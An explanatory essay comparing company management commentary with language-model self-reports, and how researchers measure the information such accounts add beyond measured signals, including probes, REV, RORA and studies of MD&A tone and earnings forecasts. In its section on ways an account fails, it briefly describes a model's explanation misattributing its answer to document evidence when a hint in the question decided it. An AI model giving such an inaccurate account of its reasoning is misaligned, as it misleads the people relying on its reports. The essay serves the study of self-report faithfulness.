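# When a Self-Report Adds Information Beyond Measured Signals: Evidence from Company Disclosure and Language Models

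## Company narratives, model self-reports and the measurements beside them

Companies and language models both produce descriptions of themselves that people can compare with measurements. A listed company publishes audited figures for its sales, profits and debts, and its managers explain those figures in prose. A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) can follow an answer with an explanation, a percentage for how sure it is, or a rating of its own state. Researchers with access to the system can also record the numbers it computed while producing the answer.

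Companies and language models both give accounts of themselves, and they may have information that the reader lacks. The reader also has measurements, so the question in both cases is whether the account adds anything to them. A *self-report* is any statement or rating that a company or model produces about its own state, reasons or prospects. A *measured signal* is a quantity that someone can obtain without relying on the company's or model's own words. *Added information* is roughly how much better the reader predicts a specified outcome with both the self-report and the measured signals than with the measured signals alone.

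Alex Kim and Valeri Nikolaev, of the University of Chicago, give an example in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Context Matter in Interpreting Financial Information?* The profitability of GameStop, a video game retailer, plummeted in 2011. Someone forecasting from the figures alone would have expected weak profits to continue. But the figures did not show that customers were delaying purchases because they expected a new generation of consoles. A reader who knew this had good reason to treat the dip as temporary. Company text can also carry news about competitors, or managers' plans and their expectations for earnings.

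### What a company publishes, and who checks it

Most US public companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. They file a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. The SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains the contents item by item.

The financial statements consist of an income statement, a balance sheet, a statement of cash flows, a statement of stockholders' equity, and explanatory notes. An independent accountant audits them and gives an opinion. An "unqualified" opinion means that the statements fairly present the company's position under the standard accounting rules; any other opinion is a reason to find out what held the auditor back. Earnings and cash flows from these statements are the obvious measured signals for companies, where "measured"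 means only that the reader can get the number without trusting the managers' prose. Managers still influence these numbers, because accounts require estimates and assumptions, such as how many customers will fail to pay. According to the guide, these judgements can significantly change reported assets, costs and net income.

Managers explain those numbers in the management commentary, which is titled Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A) in US filings. The SEC's rule for it, published in the Federal Register as *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), is meant to let investors see the company "through the eyes of management", who are best placed to know what is specific to the business. Managers must disclose known events and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to make the reported figures a poor guide to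 future ones. They must also give the underlying reasons for material changes in a line of the accounts, even when two changes within the line cancel out, as when one product gains the sales that another loses.

The SEC formally asks managers for the information that the numbers leave out, but managers have reasons to disclose less. One commenter on the draft rule feared that it would force companies to reveal confidential information such as their competitive advantages and target markets. Others pointed out that companies struggle to isolate the reasons for a change because those reasons are often interrelated. The SEC agreed that this can be hard, and encouraged managers to say so and explain how the reasons are connected as far as they can.

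Outsiders check this prose much less closely than they check the accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the whole filing, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements. SEC staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years and may query disclosures that look deficient, but the SEC does not vouch for any filing's accuracy. The auditor's role is small. Under *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017), a paragraph from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets US audit standards, the auditor should read the other text in the document and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate" it. If the text conflicts with sound accounts, the auditor asks the company to revise it. If the company refuses, the auditor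 tells the audit committee and considers stronger steps, up to withdrawing from the engagement. An explanation like GameStop's would pass this check easily, because nothing in the accounts contradicts it and the auditor does not have to find out whether customers were really waiting for consoles.

The risk-factor section covers what could go wrong. The rule, in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, calls for the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. It discourages risks that could apply to any company and puts any that remain at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". Practice has drifted from the rule. SEC chairman Paul Atkins supported extending the section to annual reports when he was a commissioner in 2005. In a February 2026 speech, covered in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled expecting two or three pages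 on what kept managers awake at night. The section is now, on average, one of the longest in the report. When the SEC began to require a summary of any risk section over fifteen pages, many companies kept the long version and added a summary on top.

Atkins asked whether managers write the section to inform investors or to defend against lawsuits. The law gives some protection to forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary statements", so listing nearly every conceivable contingency can help a company in court even if investors learn little from the list.

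Earnings calls, on which executives discuss the latest results with investors and analysts, are even less constrained. They open with prepared remarks, which the company can draft and vet in advance. Analysts then press executives on whatever the remarks left vague, and executives answer on the spot. A researcher might reasonably expect executives to reveal different amounts in the two parts. In a statement on a proposal for semiannual reporting, Atkins (2026) noted that each company alone determines how often it holds these calls. The audit opinion does not cover what executives say on them, though the ban on materially misleading statements still applies.

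### What a model says about itself

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Its self-reports take several forms.

An explanation gives reasons for an answer, such as "I classified this review as negative because the writer asks for a refund." An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce that answer. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before the answer. Because each new token depends on the text so far, these steps can influence what the model writes next. The trace may omit some of what influenced the answer, since most of the computation never appears as text.

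Stated confidence is a number or phrase for how likely an answer is to be right, such as "85% sure". A rating of an inner state is the reply to a question like "From 1 to 10, how calm are you?" In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues discuss introspection alongside metacognition, and cover self-reports about inner life in a separate part on consciousness. This separation is useful because a rating could track something measurable in the model, and so help predict its behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything.

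Model self-reports come with no signed certificate or audit opinion. The pressures behind them also differ, since managers worry about share prices, jobs and lawsuits, while a model learns how to talk about itself in training, first from human writing and later from developers rewarding some responses over others. People give reasons for what they do, so a model trained on their writing can also give fluent reasons for an answer, but those reasons may have no connection to the computation that produced it.

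The comparison with companies is weaker here. Nobody doubts that managers know things the accounts omit, but researchers still dispute whether models have *privileged access*, meaning use of information about one's own state that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks. Also, an investor sees only a small part of a company, while a researcher who runs a model can record every number it computes, including those that produce its words. In principle, a complete recording leaves almost nothing for the model's self-report to add. In practice, nobody knows how to interpret most of the recording, so the self-report only has to add information beyond the few quantities that researchers have learned to extract.

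### What researchers can measure in a model

The easiest of these quantities to compute is the probability that the model assigns to its own output. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a *log-probability* is the logarithm of such a probability. If a model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Australia is", the log-probability is ln 0.9, or about −0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the log-probability is about −2.30. Logarithms are convenient because the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer.

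A low probability means that the model also gave weight to other continuations, but it doesn't show why. Suppose a user asks for the population of Springfield, and the model's figure has a low probability. The model may not know the figure, or it may have learned the populations of several Springfields. An explanation such as "I took you to mean the one in Illinois" would suggest the second reason, much as the remark about consoles suggests a reason for GameStop's profits.

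*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. The model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The word "bank" gets a different list in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. These numbers are unlabeled, so someone has to work out what, if anything, a given pattern represents.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, or a direction in the space of activations, that reads one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher records activations on a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and uses the same sum to score new sentences. If the scores separate new sentences well, the activations contain something that correlates with the label. The model may not use that information, however, and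 the probe may be detecting an accidental difference in wording between the two groups rather than truth.

*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. One common method takes the average activations on text about sadness, subtracts the average on other text, and adds the difference while the model answers an unrelated question. The answer may turn gloomy, though adding too much turns it into nonsense. Because researchers set the state themselves, they know what an accurate self-report should mention. Researchers who study company reports can't run this test, because they can't cause a fall in demand and then check whether the company's next MD&A mentions it.

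Probe scores, log-probabilities and stated confidence come in different units, so researchers often compare them by how well they rank cases. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a signal for flagging errors might give two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks the wrong answer higher in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gets 0.5. A signal that gives every case the same value also gets 0.5, because a tie counts as half.

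### Three ways an account can fail

An account can repeat what the reader already knows. In a Federal Register rule on MD&A, the SEC noted that many companies had simply recited year-to-year changes that anyone could compute from the financial statements, despite an explicit instruction not to. "Revenue rose 8%, from $500 million to $540 million" is accurate and will be different next year, but the reader already had that information. The equivalent in a model is a *vacuous explanation*, which only restates the question and the answer, as in "This review is negative because it expresses a negative opinion."

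An account can also be *boilerplate*, text that stays much the same whatever is going on. "We face intense competition" may be true of a retailer in its best year and in its last. A model that states 90% confidence on every question, easy or hard, is also giving boilerplate. Neither repetition nor boilerplate tells the reader anything new. Researchers can detect repetition by comparing the words with the measured signals, but to detect boilerplate they need the reporter's accounts from other years or other questions.

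An account can also mislead. A company may describe a lasting loss of customers as a temporary dip, or disclose the loss truthfully in a sentence so long and dense that few readers finish it. The second case is *obfuscation* if the company chose the wording to make unfavourable information harder to extract, but that is hard to establish because a complicated business may need complicated sentences. A model's self-report may attribute its answer to evidence in a document when the deciding factor was a hint in the user's question. This misleads the reader whether or not anything like intent lies behind it.

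A false account can still be informative. Suppose a company writes "temporary headwinds" only in years when its trouble turns out to last. An investor who believed the phrase would lose money, but an analyst who had noticed that it was always false could use it to predict lasting trouble. Or suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and states 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. It is very overconfident, but its stated confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, which gives an AUROC of 1. A statement can also be true but uninformative. "Our results may fluctuate" is true of every company, and "I can make mistakes" is true of every chatbot.

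False reports remove information when they make bad states sound like good ones. If failing companies write the same things as healthy companies, no reader can tell them apart by their prose, and the deception looks like boilerplate in the data. A researcher who finds no added information therefore cannot tell from that result alone whether the reporter was hiding something or had nothing to tell. Finding a lot of added information also does not show that the reporter was honest.

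## How to measure what an account adds

To measure how much information a self-report adds, a researcher predicts the same outcome with and without it. They choose an outcome Y, such as whether a company's profit will rise next year, and collect the measured signals B and the self-report R. They train one predictor to forecast Y from B alone and another to forecast it from B and R together, then test both on *held-out* cases, which were not used in training. The added information is measured by how much better the second predictor forecasts than the first. Statisticians call this comparison *nested* because the second predictor's inputs include all of the first's.

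Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what activations add to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline and the activations together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. Then they subtract the second probe's performance from the first's. This method gives the activations no credit for what the baseline already explains and doesn't penalize them for lacking it. The same subtraction works for a company's prose or a chatbot's explanation if the predictor can take text as input.

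### Better alone, or better together

Accounting researchers distinguish relative from incremental comparisons of information. In *Relative versus Incremental Information Content*, Biddle, Seow and Siegel (1995) define a *relative* comparison as one that tests which of two measures is more informative by itself, and an *incremental* comparison as one that tests what one measure adds when the reader already has the other. They show that the two need different statistical tests. An investor who can keep only one source needs the relative comparison, but investors normally have the accounts already, so the incremental comparison matters more for commentary.

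The two answers can differ a lot. Suppose that profits keep moving in the same direction 70% of the time, that rises and falls are equally common, and that managers always correctly write either "we expect the trend to continue" or "we expect the trend to reverse". A reader with only the sentence doesn't know which way profits were moving, so they predict the next move correctly 50% of the time. A reader with only the accounts is right 70% of the time, and a reader with both is always right. The sentence is therefore 20 points less accurate than the accounts in the relative comparison, but adding it to the accounts raises accuracy by 30 points. Commentary that only repeats the accounts predicts as well as they do but adds nothing to them.

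If a self-report predicts better than a measured signal, adding it to that signal improves prediction, at least for a reader who can learn to ignore the weaker source. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The task was to predict which of five ingredients, among them garlic and butter, the model would leave out of a recipe. The model's own statement of what it would use was right 87.8% of the time, and the best probe was right 83.8% of the time. A predictor with both could ignore the probe and still get 87.8%, so on these dishes the self-report adds at least four points to the probe. It could add more if the two make different mistakes, but Agarwal did not combine them. The results also don't show whether the probe would add anything to the self-report.

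### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

A predictor can fit the cases it was trained on well without being useful for predicting new ones. With 50 companies and the frequencies of 49 words, a linear regression will usually fit all 50 outcomes exactly, even if the words are unrelated to the outcomes.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers in many fields assume a model that explains their data well will also predict well. The expected squared error on a new case comes from the randomness of the outcome, the error from using the wrong kind of model (bias), and the error from estimating the model on a limited sample (variance). Adding a self-report can reduce the bias, but it increases the variance because there is more to estimate from the same data. A relevant report can therefore make forecasts worse when there are few cases to learn from. A zero or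 negative gain on held-out cases may mean only that there was too little data to estimate how the report relates to the outcome.

Statistical significance doesn't show how much an account adds either. In a sample of 100,000, a variable with a correlation of only 0.01 with the outcome has a t-statistic of about 3.2, above the usual threshold of about 2, but explains only 0.01% of the variance. In *The Explanatory Power of Explanatory Variables*, Ohlson, Johannesson and Zhai (2020) replicated ten published accounting studies that had relied on significant t-statistics. In eight of them, the main variable contributed effectively nothing to explaining the outcome.

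### Counting the gain in bits

Researchers can score the two predictors by accuracy, but information theory offers a finer unit. The *entropy* of an outcome, H(Y), is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of whatever happens. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* I(Y;B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces the entropy of Y, and *conditional mutual information* is the further reduction from R:

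I(Y;R|B) = I(Y;R,B) − I(Y;B)

In an invented group of companies, half will increase their profits next year. Before anyone reads anything, the uncertainty is 1 bit per company. For each company, a predictor given the accounts assigns a 70% probability to one of the two outcomes. It is right in 70% of cases (so its forecasts are *calibrated*), and equally accurate whichever outcome it favours. The remaining uncertainty is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.881 bits. When the predictor is also given the commentary, it states 76% and is right in 76% of cases, which leaves about 0.795 bits. The accounts alone reduced the uncertainty by 0.119 bits, and the accounts and commentary together reduced it by 0.205. The commentary therefore added 0.086 bits, about a tenth of the uncertainty that remained after the accounts.

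The same rise in accuracy could come with a loss of information. If the second predictor were still right 76% of the time but assigned 95% probability to each of its answers, its average penalty would be 1.09 bits, which is worse than if it assigned 50% every time.

Accuracy can also miss a real gain. Suppose the commentary divides the companies with a 70% chance of higher profits into two equal groups, one with an 85% chance and one with a 55% chance. It also divides the rest, which have a 30% chance, into equal groups with 15% and 45% chances. The best guess for each company is the same as before, so accuracy stays at 70%. But the uncertainty falls by 0.080 bits to about 0.801, and an investor deciding how much to bet would want to know which group a company was in.

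### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information assumes a reader who can find any pattern, however well hidden. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces this ideal reader with a chosen class of predictors, V. A predictor's penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true outcome. The *V-entropy* H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. *V-information* is how much lower that penalty is than the lowest V can achieve without X.

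V-information is ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information equals the variance that a regression explains, which is R² times the variance of the outcome. An accounting study that reports the rise in R² from adding a text variable therefore already measures usable information for readers who can only combine variables in a weighted sum.

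For readers with limited ability to process information, processing it for them can create usable information. Decryption does this, as does a clear summary of a dense footnote, even if every fact in the summary was already in the footnote. Obfuscation reduces usable information without removing any facts.

Hewitt and colleagues extended the idea to readers who already have a baseline:

I_V(R → Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

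In their experiment, R was a layer of activations and B was the model's fixed vector for each word. They tested ELMo, an early language model with two layers above those vectors, on identifying parts of speech. In the relative comparison, the first layer provided 0.20 bits more than the word vectors, and the second provided 0.16 bits more. When the probes also received the word vectors, the first layer added 0.22 bits and the second added 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit came from missing information about the word itself, which the baseline could supply.

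Researchers still have to choose the class V. Xu and colleagues point out that a very flexible class can overfit a limited sample, while a very simple one may miss the relationship.

### REV and the problem of leaked answers

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first automatic metric for new information in written explanations. Earlier metrics compared a predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, so an explanation could score well just by repeating the answer. For example, a model asked where to keep mushrooms fresh might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator. A predictor that reads this explanation will choose "refrigerator" more often, although the explanation gives no reason.

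REV puts that empty sentence into the baseline. For each question and answer, a language model combines the two into a plain statement, b, which serves as the vacuous explanation. Chen and colleagues then train two evaluators on human-written explanations. Both are copies of T5 Large, a text model from Google. One, g′, predicts the answer y from b alone, and the other, g, predicts it from b and the explanation r. Each explanation gets its own score:

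REV = log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If g′ assigns "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 and g assigns it 0.8 given the explanation that cold slows spoilage, the score is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. If the explanation leaves the probability at 0.5, the score is zero. If it lowers the probability to 0.4, the score is −0.32 bits, because the explanation makes the answer it is supposed to support less likely. The average score over a test set estimates the conditional V-information.

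Chen and colleagues compared REV with two accuracy-based metrics on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with human-written explanations. All three metrics ranked the human explanations highest, but the accuracy-based metrics also gave high scores to vacuous statements, while REV gave them low ones. REV's ranking of four kinds of explanation also matched crowdworkers' judgements more closely.

An explanation can get a high REV score even when the model's answer is wrong. GPT-3 answered 77% of commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, 59%. Their explanations still had similar average scores, 0.92 and 0.99, because they supported whatever answer the model gave.

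*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that REV was still vulnerable to *label leakage*, where an explanation gives away the answer. The vacuous baseline also states the answer, so if an evaluator learns to read the answer from the baseline, a good explanation has almost no uncertainty left to remove. The paper tested several metrics on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. The human explanations list relevant facts, and the bare answer is a sentence such as "The answer is True."

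| Metric | Relevant facts | Facts plus bare answer | Vacuous statement | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Quality (accuracy gain) | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a row. The bare answer scores higher than the facts on both accuracy gain and REV. Jiang and colleagues also found that restating the question scored 0.436 under REV, whose baseline evaluator is given the vacuous statement but not the original question.

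RORA uses the question as the baseline and trains its evaluator to ignore leaked answers. A small model first predicts the answer from the explanation alone, and the words it relies on most are treated as suspected leaks. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The evaluator then trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in one version but not in the others. RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of individual explanations, compared with 0.05 for REV, which is a clear improvement but still modest. REV's failure also depends on the task. On ECQA, where each question has its own answer options, REV ranked human explanations well above both vacuous statements and bare answers.

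*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) applies the same kind of quantity to each step of a reasoning trace, measuring how much the step reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports the usable information in explanations for seven datasets. The values range from −0.222 on SST2, where the task is to judge whether film reviews are positive, to 0.178 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other five are within 0.005 of zero. Explanations seem to help when the answer takes several steps to work out, though one dataset at each end of the range is weak evidence for that.

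*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor and tests it on new cases. It covers only numerical explanations, which give each input a weight. It also checks how well any explanation of that form could do, which is useful because a low score may reflect either a poor explanation or a model too complicated for such explanations to describe.

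### Managers have outside knowledge, but models compute their reports

A manager may know facts that are not in the books, as in the GameStop example, so even a reader with unlimited skill could learn something from the commentary.

A model's self-report has no such outside source, because the model computes it from its activations. Call the complete set of activations A. The report is then a function of A and the random draws that pick each token from the model's probabilities. A basic theorem, the *data processing inequality*, says that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. If the random draws have nothing to do with the outcome, it follows that

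I(Y;R|A) = 0

A reader with unlimited ability to analyze all the activations would learn nothing new from the report. Such a reader would hardly need the activations either, because the model computes them from its input. *Don't Ask* (2026) recalls the argument from earlier work on probes that activations cannot contain more information about a task than the input does, so the useful question is how easily someone can extract that information.

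The random draws do matter when the report comes before the outcome and influences it. In a reasoning trace, one randomly sampled word may lead the model to a different answer. The trace then contains information about the answer that was not in the activations recorded before the model began writing.

Real readers can extract only some of the information in a model's internal signals. A typical probe reads a single layer, while the model can combine information across many layers before it writes anything. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore treats a probe's margin over chance as a lower bound on the linearly available information. A self-report can add to such a probe by stating information that was present in the signals but that the probe couldn't extract. This gain shows only that the particular probe missed something, and a better probe might remove it. It is not yet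 evidence of privileged access, because an outsider might have predicted the same outcome from the input and the answer.

### The outcome and the baseline decide the answer

Agarwal's recipe experiment shows how much the choice of B affects the result. A predictor that always makes the more common guess, ignoring both the dish and the ingredient, is right 65.0% of the time, and every probe beats it. The model left out garlic for only 19% of dishes and heavy cream for 94%, so a predictor that uses only each ingredient's omission rate is right 77.4% of the time. Against this second baseline, the probes at layer 8 add nothing and the best probe adds 6.4 points, while the self-report still adds 10.4 points.

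In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), probes could predict which items a model would fail on. But in Chinese, a baseline using four features of an item's difficulty did better than every probe. So did the average failure rate of five other models on the same item, which uses no information from inside the model being tested. The probes could still help flag likely errors, but they may have been detecting only hard questions rather than an internal sense of not knowing.

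A baseline can also be too strong. If B includes the share price a week after the filing, it already reflects trading by investors who read the commentary. The commentary may then add nothing to B precisely because it was informative. A test of what investors learned from the commentary has to limit B to signals available just before they could read it.

The choice of Y matters as much. REV measures how well an explanation supports the answer that comes with it, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer scores well. If Y is the correct answer instead, the same explanation may score below zero. In Normalized Simulatability Gain, Y is the model's own behaviour, and the score measures how much the model's explanation helps an outsider predict it. Even a bad reason can therefore be informative if the model reliably acts on it. When researchers compare stated confidence with token probabilities,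 Y is usually whether the answer was right, and they can split the variance the two signals explain into shared and unique parts. Likewise, a company's commentary might help predict bankruptcy but add nothing to a forecast of next quarter's sales.

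## What management commentary adds to the accounting figures

Researchers usually test commentary against a company's later results or its share price. Later results show whether the text contained information about the business. The share price also depends on what investors already knew and whether they believed what they read. If a retailer's MD&A announces forty new stores that every analyst already knew about, the text may improve a revenue forecast based on the accounts without moving the price. The price can also rise because the wording is cheerful, even if the text contains no new information about the business.

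### Tone and share prices

The simplest studies count words. In *The Incremental Information Content of Tone Change in Management Discussion and Analysis* (2008), Feldman, Govindaraj and colleagues used a Harvard word list to count the positive and negative words in the management discussion and analysis (MD&A) sections of 170,056 quarterly and annual filings by US companies, most of them from late 1995 to mid-2006. They defined tone as the positive count minus the negative count, divided by the sum of the two. To measure tone change, they subtracted the average tone of the company's filings over the previous 400 days from the new filing's tone, then divided by the standard deviation of tone in those earlier filings. A filing with 60 positive and 40 negative words has a tone of 0.2. If the company's recent filings averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the new filing's tone change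 is −2.

The measured signals were the earnings surprise, operating cash flow and accruals. The earnings surprise is the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts, or the previous year's earnings if no analyst made a forecast. Accruals are earnings minus operating cash flow, which is roughly the profit the company has not received in cash. The outcome was the return on the company's shares minus the return on a portfolio of similar companies.

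In the three days around the filing, the fifth of companies whose tone improved most returned 0.1 percentage points more than their benchmark, and the fifth whose tone worsened most returned 0.3 points less. The gap between the top and bottom fifths by earnings surprise was five times as large. The correlation between tone change and these returns was only 0.014, so tone change by itself explains about 0.02% of their variance. With so many filings, even an effect this small is statistically significant.

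Most of this reaction was to negative words, and an increase in positive words had no detectable effect. Investors may reasonably discount good news from managers, who have an interest in reporting it. Feldman and colleagues cite Kothari and Short's 2003 study of 887 companies, in which negative language in the MD&A raised a company's cost of capital but positive language did not lower it.

Prices also kept moving in the direction of the tone change until the next earnings announcement. In a regression that included the earnings surprise, companies whose tone improved most returned 1.2 percentage points more over this period than those whose tone worsened most. The corresponding gap for the earnings surprise was 5.8 points. This drift suggests that investors initially reacted too little to the text, since prices would have reversed after an overreaction.

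It is less clear that an investor who already used the earnings surprise would have gained from reading the text. A strategy of buying companies with the best surprises and betting against those with the worst earned 6.0% a quarter before trading costs. Requiring an extreme tone change in the same direction raised this to 7.2%, but the difference had a t-statistic of only 1.36. The main regressions include only one financial signal at a time, so they don't show how much tone adds to all three together.

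Feldman and colleagues found that tone was informative only when measured as a change from the company's own past filings. When they compared each filing with earlier filings from the whole industry, tone added nothing detectable beyond accruals and the earnings surprise. This makes sense if some companies always write cheerfully as boilerplate. Other researchers compare a company's filings from year to year without classifying any words as good or bad.

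### Forecasting the results themselves

Some commentary contains specific facts that the accounts leave out. Suppose two retailers both report that revenue grew by 10%, but one opened 10% more stores while the other sold 10% more in the stores it already had. The second retailer can probably grow further without paying for new buildings. Cole and Jones (2004) recorded store openings and closings, sales growth at comparable stores, planned openings and planned capital spending disclosed in the MD&As of 150 retail companies from 1996 to 1999. Together, these details helped explain future revenue and earnings in regressions that already included figures from the financial statements. They also helped explain share returns in the same period.

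Planned store openings are a clear example of outside knowledge, since no analysis of past accounts can reveal a plan that managers have not yet carried out. But explaining outcomes within a sample is easier than predicting new ones. The method also needs someone to decide in advance which facts matter in each industry, since planned store openings would be useless for analyzing a bank with no branches.

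In a stricter test, *Using MD&A to Improve Earnings Forecasts* (Bochkay and Levine, 2019) predicted companies' return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' equity) one year ahead and checked the forecasts out of sample. Models that used the MD&A and financial variables were more accurate than models that used the financial variables alone. For small companies and those with few analysts, the models with the MD&A were also at least as accurate as the analysts' consensus. That comparison is demanding because analysts can read the commentary too and have sources the models lacked.

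Management commentary may stop improving earnings forecasts when economic conditions change sharply. *Does Text in MD&A Improve Earnings Forecasts?* (2013) represents each MD&A by its word counts and uses a form of ridge regression, which limits overfitting by keeping the weights on individual words small. The text improved forecasts considerably overall, but it appeared uninformative in downturns and other periods of major economic change. The paper concludes that managers do not give a reliable analysis of their business in those periods, when investors most need it.

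The predictor could also have failed because the meaning of the words changed. In ordinary years, companies that write about "restructuring" might tend to recover, and the predictor would be fitted to that pattern. In a recession, companies might use the same word before further losses. The commentary could still help a reader who understood the new circumstances, even though a formula fitted to ordinary years made wrong predictions from it. A researcher could check this by training the predictor on one downturn and testing it on another, though there are few downturns to use.

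*Signal or noise?* (Yin and Madelaine, 2026) also found no robust improvement in earnings predictions from adding the topics of annual reports to 21 financial variables. The study used 5,250 reports that S&P 500 companies filed between 2013 and 2023 to predict whether earnings per share would rise the next year by more than their recent trend. It measured the share of each report devoted to topics such as renewable energy or corporate governance. The result held across three kinds of predictive model, although the MD&A and risk-factor sections were more predictive than other parts of the report.

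This result contradicts Bochkay and Levine's less than it seems to. Topic shares measure what a company writes about, so a report that describes collapsing demand can look much like one that describes booming demand. Yin and Madelaine also took the members of the S&P 500 in February 2024 and traced them back to 2013, so their sample omits companies that failed or shrank out of the index before then, whose commentary might have been the most useful. Their result does show that giving a standard algorithm more text is not enough.

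### When text changes what a number means

In all of these tests, text could help by pointing towards good or bad results on its own. But the remark about GameStop's customers is useful mainly because it changes how much a fall in profit matters. Commentary can also clarify a rise in inventory, which may mean that customers have stopped buying or that the company is preparing for higher demand. Feldman and colleagues describe a study by Sun (2007) of 568 manufacturers whose MD&As explained an increase in inventory. Companies that gave favourable explanations later had higher profitability and sales growth.

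Kim and Nikolaev (2024) tested for this effect in *Context-Based Interpretation of Financial Information*. They used annual MD&As from 1995 to 2020, according to Chicago Booth's *Large Language Models Can Improve Stock Market Forecasts*. They first picked out the sentences about earnings and passed them through BERT, a Google language model that converts text into long lists of numbers, or vectors. Word counts are the same for "demand fell while costs rose" and "costs fell while demand rose", but BERT's vectors also depend on how the words fit together.

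They then combined these context vectors with current and earlier earnings and cash flows, and trained neural networks to predict whether earnings, cash flows and share returns would go up or down. In the fully connected network, text and numbers could interact at every stage. The partially connected network allowed interactions only within the text and within the numbers. Roughly, the partially connected network adds a score computed from the text to one computed from the numbers, while in the fully connected network the text can change how a number affects the prediction.

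A small invented case shows why this matters. Profits either rose or fell this year, and the managers correctly describe the change as either lasting or temporary. A lasting change continues next year, and a temporary one reverses:

| This year's profit | Managers' description | Next year's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Lasting | Rises |
| Rose | Temporary | Falls |
| Fell | Lasting | Falls |
| Fell | Temporary | Rises |

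Suppose a predictor gives one score to the profit change and another to the description, and forecasts a rise when their sum is positive. It gets the two rises right only if (rose + lasting) and (fell + temporary) are both positive, and the two falls right only if (rose + temporary) and (fell + lasting) are both negative. But each pair adds up to the same total, rose + fell + lasting + temporary, which can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of scores gets all four cases right. A predictor can get them all right if it reverses the effect of the profit change on its forecast when the description is "temporary".

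In the real data, the fully connected network did better, with accuracy 3.64 percentage points higher for short-term share returns, as Kim and Nikolaev report in the CLS Blue Sky Blog. This is a large difference, since even refined models rarely predict the direction of returns correctly more than 60% of the time. They also found that interactions between text and numbers contributed more than the text did directly. This may partly explain why studies that only add a tone score to a regression find such small effects.

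The 3.64 points measure the value of letting the commentary interact with the numbers, not the gain from adding commentary to the accounts, because both networks received the commentary. The fully connected network is also more flexible, which could help it for other reasons, although Kim and Nikolaev argue that useless connections would normally make it worse on new cases. A useful test would be to repeat the comparison with each company's figures paired with another company's text, since an advantage that came from context should then disappear.

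The result may also reflect hindsight, because Google released BERT in 2018 and its training text could describe events that the networks were supposed to predict. It needs independent replication, particularly because the two researchers withdrew another paper on company text in October 2025, after a co-author tried to replicate key results and could not. That paper, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), had reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures explained market reactions better than the originals did. It was a separate project, and its withdrawal does not show that the 3.64 points are wrong.

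The GameStop example comes from their work on profitability, *Profitability context and the cross section of stock returns*. A standard model gives current profitability the same weight for every company when it forecasts future profitability. Kim and Nikolaev let the weight depend on the text:

expected future profitability = a(text) + b(text) × current profitability

In an invented example, if the weight b is 0.8, a fall of 10 points in profitability lowers the forecast by 8 points. If the text suggests that customers are only waiting for new consoles, b might drop to 0.2, and the same fall would lower the forecast by 2 points. Kim and Nikolaev report in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that investment strategies based on the adjusted measure earned about 5.8% a year beyond what standard risk factors explain.

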